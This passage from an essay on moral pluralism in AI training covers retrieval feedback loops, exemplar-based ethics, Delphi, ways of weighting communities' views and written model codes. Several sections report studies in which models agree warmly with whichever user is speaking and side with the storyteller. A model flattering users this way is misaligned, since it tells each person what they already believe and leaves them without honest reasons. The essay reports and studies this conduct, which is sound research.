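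Liao and colleagues conclude that a wish to belong can substantially reshape the agents' initial dispositions. In a survey, people also chose cooperation more often when the scenario included a cooperative role model. But the same model simulated every follower, so its own tendencies may account for part of the convergence. The followers also learned from text in their prompts, without any change to the model's weights.

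### A loop that needs no retraining

Search can create such a loop in products people already use. Many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), and the same model may have written some of those pages. Druck and Smith simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* (2026). A model answered questions such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, ten times each, using pages that commercial chatbots had cited when answering the same questions. The researchers then had the model expand some of its answers into online articles, added the articles to the sources for the next round, and repeated the process.

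In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, covering 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In the Twitch example, the researchers replaced one source per round. At first, some streamers appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all the answers or none. One had gone from half the answers to all of them, while another who had appeared often was no longer mentioned. Different streamers remained each time the researchers repeated the simulation, so the result depended partly on chance. When the sources included no articles written by the model itself, its answers did not converge.

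A single article written by the model was sometimes enough to start the process. Druck and Smith found that models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after controlling for source quality. Such a preference could quickly harm minority views. If nine pages about ageing parents discuss several options and the tenth is the assistant's own article in favour of paid help, that article may have more than a tenth of the influence on the answer.

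New human writing would slow the process in reality, but the simulations add none, and one version of them replaces all the original pages after the first round. The questions concern products, people and practical advice, not contested moral cases. Druck and Smith work for a marketing company that has its own tool for tracking prompts, and they chose many of the questions because marketers care about them. Still, the loop is fast because each answer draws on about ten documents instead of a whole training set. The loop can also connect different models. Druck and Smith cite a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which models that shared a database of texts grew more alike.

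### Why a thousand contributors may be far fewer sources

These loops affect anyone who tries to collect a plural exemplar set from people. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people what the daughter should do. Answering on their own, 60% would recommend paid help, 30% the care home and 10% moving in. But 40% of the contributors, spread evenly across the three views, first ask the same chatbot and adopt its answer, which is always paid help. The developer then receives 76% of answers for paid help, 18% for the care home and 6% for moving in. The effective number of views falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

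The effective number of sources falls much further, to about 91 for a thousand signers, if we count the 400 assisted letters as one source and each of the other 600 as its own. If 10% of the letters were assisted, it would be about 630. A majority among such letters is also weaker evidence that a view is right, because Condorcet's jury theorem requires independent votes.

This example assumes that people copy the chatbot's verdict, but most people probably don't. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a social loop in which people and institutions read, edit, reject and reuse what models write. This loop works without retraining, and it shapes the text that later models learn from. The paper reports estimates that by late 2024 language models had helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. These estimates don't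 measure how often that help changed what the writers meant.

Some experiments do find effects on content. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with a model set to favour one side of a debate shifted the arguments people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. They also cite a study in which writing suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that ideas from a model made individual stories seem more creative but also made the stories more similar to one another. A suggestion can therefore help one person while reducing variety across the group, and readers can't detect that loss from a single piece of writing.

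Recruiting across countries and religions would not solve this problem if the recruits consult similar models. A developer could ask contributors to write their verdict before using any chatbot, and record whether they used one for the reasons. This would be easier to check if they wrote in person. The developer could also use letters from before chatbots became common, but these leave out people who were too young to write then, and views may have changed since. Some letters written with a chatbot's help could still be kept. A daughter who uses a chatbot to improve the English of her argument from duty is still expressing her own view.

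Most of the experiments that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite cover a single session or a limited sample, so they cannot show whether people's moral views are converging over months or years. A direct test would assign people to use one model, several different models or none for a long period, and ask them about contested cases before and after. Qiu and colleagues suggest one practical method, a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. If the verdicts and reasons of people using one model grew more alike than those of people using several, that would be good evidence that variety among models protects variety in their users' moral views.

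## Which exemplars to include, and whether a wider range improves judgment

A developer who managed to collect a thousand independent letters about the father would still have to decide which ones a model should imitate and how much weight to give each. Collecting them assumes that imitating good examples leads to good judgment. Philosophers of education have long argued over that assumption about children, and much of what they say applies to models too.

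### The case for learning ethics from examples

Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, bases ethics on examples of good people. She compares "good person" to "gold", a word people used for thousands of years without knowing gold's atomic structure. They could point to a piece and mean whatever is the same stuff as that. She proposes that good persons are likewise "persons like that", where "that" refers to someone such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. We identify these people through admiration, which she thinks we can generally trust if it survives reflection and other people's criticism. She defines other moral concepts by reference to them. A right act is the one an admirable person would think the balance of reasons favours, and a duty is an act such a person would feel guilty for not doing.

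On this view, the daughter can ask what an aunt she admires would think best without needing a theory of filial obligation, and work out later what makes the aunt a good guide. This also appeals to developers, because many people have judged well when a parent's safety outweighs his independence, though nobody has written a satisfactory rule for it. Zagzebski also cites research that distinguishes just, brave and caring exemplars. A just adviser and a caring one might advise the daughter differently, which is a reason to learn from both.

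In *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?*, Han supports this approach with evidence from AI. Programs that diagnose illness by fixed if-then rules do acceptably on well-defined cases but badly on irregular ones, and systems that learn from examples adapt better. Because human moral life is more complicated still, Han concludes that pupils need examples even more than machines do. He borrows a comparison with the decathlon, in which an athlete who has trained for each event separately still has to learn from an experienced decathlete how to divide her energy among them.

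The evidence is weaker for ethics than for diagnosis, because researchers can check a diagnosis against what the patient turns out to have but can't check advice about the father in the same way. Han also shifts between two meanings of "exemplar". A moral exemplar in his sense is a person of all-round excellence, while a training example can be any text, including a cruel forum post. Training also doesn't require a model to admire what it imitates. Any admiration comes from the people who choose the examples, and their disapproval matters too. Birondo (2017), in *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, a review of Zagzebski's later book, notes that the book gives contempt a central role alongside admiration, and people express a similar disapproval when they reject answers in preference training.

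### Which objections more exemplars can answer

People often admire the wrong person. In *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, Stueber (2023) points to the admiration for Hitler that helped bring about the Second World War and the Holocaust. Zagzebski accepts that a whole community could be so wrong about its exemplars that even its concept of the good is mistaken. Adding more exemplars from that community would repeat the mistake, but exemplars from other communities could expose it if those communities don't share it. Han adds that a few good examples may do little against a prejudice that is widespread in a society, and he compares this to a language model that learns discriminatory speech from its pretraining text.

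A second objection is that an imitator can copy a verdict without the reasons for it. *Imitating or Emulating?* (Engelen and Archer, 2025) describes someone who helps an injured stranger only because his hero once did the same. He does the right thing, but he isn't moved by the stranger's need. *The Hazards of Role Modelling* (Carr, 2023) likewise argues that moral education should help pupils understand why conduct is wrong. Carr also insists that virtue must come from free choice and not from deliberate shaping by others. The worry about reasons applies directly to a model, though it is unclear what free choice would mean for one.

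More exemplars help if they clarify the lesson of earlier ones or add considerations that those overlook. Suppose the columnist advises a father who understands his risks to stay at home. A model could learn from this to respect an informed choice, or merely to keep old people in their houses. A second letter, in which she recommends a care home for a father with dementia who keeps leaving the gas on, fits only the first lesson. Han calls learning this kind of lesson *emulation*, in which the learner extracts a general strategy from the example and applies it in new situations, whereas an imitator only copies the behaviour. Here the variety of cases helped, since both letters came from the same columnist. Other sources add considerations that she overlooks, such as what the daughter owes her father.

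A good exemplar may be the wrong one for a particular person to follow. Engelen and Archer imagine an impatient man who admires a patient volunteer and fails when he tries to do her work. Similarly, if a retired aunt with a spare room took in her mother, her example may mislead a niece who works full time an hour away. A wide range of exemplars helps, as long as the model notices which exemplar's family is most like the niece's.

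Adding more exemplars does least to answer the objection about authority. A programmer who writes a rule has to state it, so other people can dispute it. Campolo and Schwerzmann (2023) argue in *From rules to examples* that machine learning exercises authority less openly, because people first turn data into examples, for instance by labelling it, and the norms then emerge implicitly. Someone who files the letters about the father under "safe" and "unsafe" has already made safety the main question. Ten million letters filed this way would have the same slant as a hundred, and might look more like a neutral record of what people think.

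Letting many people choose the exemplars reduces any one person's influence over the choice. Engelen and Archer note that a teacher who picks Martin Luther King over Malcolm X, or the reverse, is already steering pupils on whether violent protest can be legitimate. They therefore asked about 1,000 university students whom they morally admired, and the most common answer was their mothers. Exercises in which the students imagined or copied their exemplar's behaviour had no systematic, statistically significant effect on measures such as compassion. Engelen and Archer also concede that a pupil who chooses her own hero may still defer to that hero instead of thinking. A developer who lets contributors choose the exemplars faces the same problem, and still decides which contributors to ask.

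### Delphi and its million verdicts

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI tested large-scale learning from verdicts with Delphi, a model that judged short descriptions of conduct in terms such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Its training set held 1.7 million judgments, largely from crowdworkers in the United States. People who checked Delphi's answers accepted 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 when it was given no examples. This shows that a model can learn a population's common moral judgments well enough to apply them to new cases, but not that those judgments were right or that people elsewhere would accept them.

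Delphi also changed its verdicts for poor reasons. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, from the American think tank the R Street Institute, reports that Delphi rejected lying to protect a friend but approved of it when the liar was "a woman". The institute blames Delphi for adding up averages and treating them as ethics. But averaging alone wouldn't explain this reversal unless the crowdworkers judged women's lies more leniently. More probably, the model had learned patterns of wording that only partly matched the reasons behind their verdicts.

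Critics objected to Delphi itself as well as to its errors. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) summarises the critics' argument that sorting conduct into fixed labels is a category error because it flattens the variety of values and leaves out deliberation. Delphi's developers replied that it was a research prototype for predicting Americans' judgments and was never meant to give advice. They later acknowledged its limited cultural awareness and its biases. Their description of the research is fair, but a user who typed in a question and read "it's wrong" could easily mistake a prediction about Americans' judgments for a moral ruling.

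Delphi was trained on far more exemplars than most collections of moral advice contain, but nearly all were short verdicts from a narrow population. It might have learned more about why people disagree from a few thousand letters in which people from several countries gave reasons for their judgments.

### Three ways to weight two communities

No set of exemplars can include everything, and some exclusions are easy to defend. A letter telling the daughter to empty her father's bank account would widen the range of views but make the model worse. After removing such letters, a developer still has to decide how much weight to give each remaining view.

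Suppose 1,000 people write to the daughter, 900 from a larger community and 100 from a smaller one. In the larger community, 70% recommend paid help at home, 20% the care home and 10% that he move in with her. In the smaller one, 80% recommend that he move in, and 10% recommend each of the other two options. A developer could count every person equally, give each community half the total weight, or have reviewers keep only the letters they consider well reasoned. Suppose the reviewers keep 160 of the 640 letters for paid help, 60 of the 170 for moving in, and 180 of the 190 for the care home, many of them from nurses who explain the medical risks.

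| Weighting | Paid help at home | Care home | Daughter's house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person equally | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Every community equally | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| Only letters judged well reasoned | 40% | 45% | 15% |

All three sets contain every view, and none gives one view nearly all the weight. But if developers trained a perfect imitator on each set and sampled at a temperature close to zero, the first imitator would always recommend paid help, the second would always recommend moving in, and the third would always recommend the care home.

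Counting people equally is appealing because nobody's opinion matters more than anyone else's. But a small community's view will rarely be the most common one, however important it is to the people who hold it. Giving communities equal weight protects that view, though each member of the smaller community then counts nine times as much as each member of the larger one. The result also depends on where someone draws the boundaries. If the larger community is split into town and country groups with identical opinions, and each of the three groups gets a third of the weight, paid help rises to 50% and moving in falls to 33%.

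Weighting by quality makes most sense where some letters are mistaken, for example about what a care home costs. On the choice between duty and independence, reviewers may be rewarding writers who reason as they do, or who write fluent English. A developer can look for this bias by comparing how often reviewers keep letters for each view, as they would with an automatic judge. In the example, reviewers kept 95% of the letters for the care home and 25% of those for paid help, a difference the developer would need to explain.

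The choice of weights matters less if the model presents several views in one reply, since all three sets contain the same three options. It would still affect which option comes first and how much space each gets.

### Why a wider range is not yet judgment

Besides knowing what various people would say, a good adviser notices that nobody has mentioned whether the father can manage the stairs, and asks. She decides which considerations matter most in this case. She changes her mind when she learns something relevant, but not just because the daughter is annoyed.

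Researchers seldom test for these abilities. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 75% compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, 48% asked for any justification, and 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and only one required a model to pick out the morally relevant details from raw information. A roadmap by Google DeepMind researchers, published in *Nature* in 2026, similarly distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter). Because so few studies test competence, there is little direct evidence on whether a wider range of exemplars improves it.

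A model may represent many views without weighing them. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates how far a dilemma fits consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which focus respectively on outcomes, duties and character. They divided these into 15 more specific theories and used 30 cases for each, including some that a language model wrote to fill gaps. The system's classification accuracy was 88.9%. Its output could show the daughter that her problem is mostly about duty and partly about outcomes, which may help her think about it. But it wouldn't settle which should prevail, because Aijaz and colleagues leave the choice of theory for the final verdict to the user's preference or the system's design.

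A model can also use its range to agree with everyone. Suppose the daughter says she is inclined towards the care home, and the model supports her. Her brother says their father should stay where he is, and the model supports him just as warmly. Across all users, the model's answers might match the population's opinions perfectly, yet neither sibling hears a reason to reconsider. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that the usual definitions of pluralism miss this failure because they apply to a model's answers as a whole, while each user sees only the answers to her own prompts. If they are right, training on many viewpoints could make the problem worse by giving the model a persuasive version of whatever each user already believes.

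Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a model should do three things: state the limits of any view it expresses, point out conflicts of values instead of smoothing them over, and revise its position in response to reasons, not pressure. For example, it should not give way because a daughter insists for the third time that a care home is best for her father, but it should reconsider if she adds that he has begun to forget his medicine. In a small test on contested questions, with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o, they found that both models shifted towards agreement and scored low on principled revision. The models are no longer recent, and the score depends on someone's idea of what counts as a principled reason, as the paper discusses.

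In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a small Gemma model to test whether learning to argue well improves judgment more than collecting verdicts does. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five positions, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and care ethics. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, compared every pair for quality of argument, and learned to write more like the better ones.

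| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became firmer and more consistent, and used words like "must" and "should" more often. It became no better at resisting the storyteller and slightly worse at understanding fables. A daughter reading its advice might reasonably mistake its confident tone for better judgment. The model also became less consistent at judging a separate set of human-written arguments, where it failed to settle on a winner in 47% of pairs, up from 34% before training.

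The experiment is a limited test of range because it used one small model, and because choosing the moral of a fable tests reading as well as ethics. Each answer also argued from a single assigned position, so the training never rewarded the model for weighing care against duty in the same reply. A model trained to weigh them together might improve more.

A side experiment tested the choice of exemplars more directly by giving the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt. With carefully chosen examples, the model's verdict changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with the storyteller in 26.8% of cases, down from 45.3%. With random examples, the order changed its verdict 4.3% of the time, still less often than with no examples, but it sided with the storyteller slightly more often than before, at 48.8%. The chosen examples also had drawbacks. The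 model accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, and it declared 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5. What behaviour the examples show can therefore matter more than whether there are any, and examples that correct one fault may introduce another.

### Written codes and the case for a firm standard

The main alternative to relying on exemplars is a written code. Its great advantage is that people can read it and object to a particular sentence, which is nearly impossible with a million letters. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains its reasons and favours judgment over strict rules, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. On contested political questions, it directs Claude to give balanced information and by default not to volunteer an opinion, but not to invent balance where the evidence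 is clear. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec direct its models to give the strongest case for each significant view, but to give the views proportionate attention, so that a minority opinion doesn't look as widely accepted as a majority one.

Neither code settles the father's case. If OpenAI's rule applied, someone would still have to decide whether it is a minority opinion that he should move in with his daughter, and the two communities would answer differently. Anthropic's reticence about politics may not cover a private family decision, and a friend who refused to say what she thought would not help the daughter much.

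A company can also let the public help write the code, though this doesn't guarantee a wider range of views in it. In 2023, *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on each other's proposals. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias across nine categories than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and performed as well on language and mathematics. But the organisers kept principles that won support across opinion groups, so they left out a proposal to put the common good before individual rights and an opposing one to put individual liberty before collective welfare. This is a sensible way to find shared rules, but it removes the disagreement at the centre of the father's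 case.

Defenders of a single firm standard have good arguments, especially about safety. A developer can test a model against a fixed standard and notice when it fails. A user who wants help emptying her father's account should get the same refusal however she describes her family's traditions, and a model that adopts any requested viewpoint may be easier to persuade to help her. A common standard is also fairer, since two daughters with the same problem should get equally careful advice.

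The R Street Institute replies that diversity is safer, because a flaw in a morality shared by every system would affect them all, while models with different values could check one another. This is a good reason for having several developers and several approaches. But diversity doesn't help much against deliberate misuse, since someone who wants help with a theft needs only one model that will provide it. The more the models differ on theft, the more likely she is to find one. Protection against such requests depends on the most permissive model available, so every model needs the same minimum standard.

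The institute's own proposal includes firm limits. It would let general-purpose models develop different moral outlooks within the law, but hold systems that perform surgery or similar work to a strict professional code. The institute also praises two religious assistants, Magisterium AI and Rebbe.io, for keeping to Catholic teaching and rabbinic sources respectively. Such narrowness is easier to defend when it is openly declared, because a daughter who consults one of these assistants knows whose view she is getting. She can't know that when a general assistant favours paid help without saying so.

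A firm code and exemplars from several traditions can work together if they govern different things. The code can forbid helping with theft, and require the model to give honest figures about care homes and ask what the father wants. The exemplars can then show how thoughtful people weigh his safety, his wishes and his daughter's duties within those rules. They also affect how the model interprets the code. If a single teacher model writes every demonstration of "respect the father's wishes", and in each one he stays at home with paid help, a model may learn that respect requires this, even though the code never mentions it.
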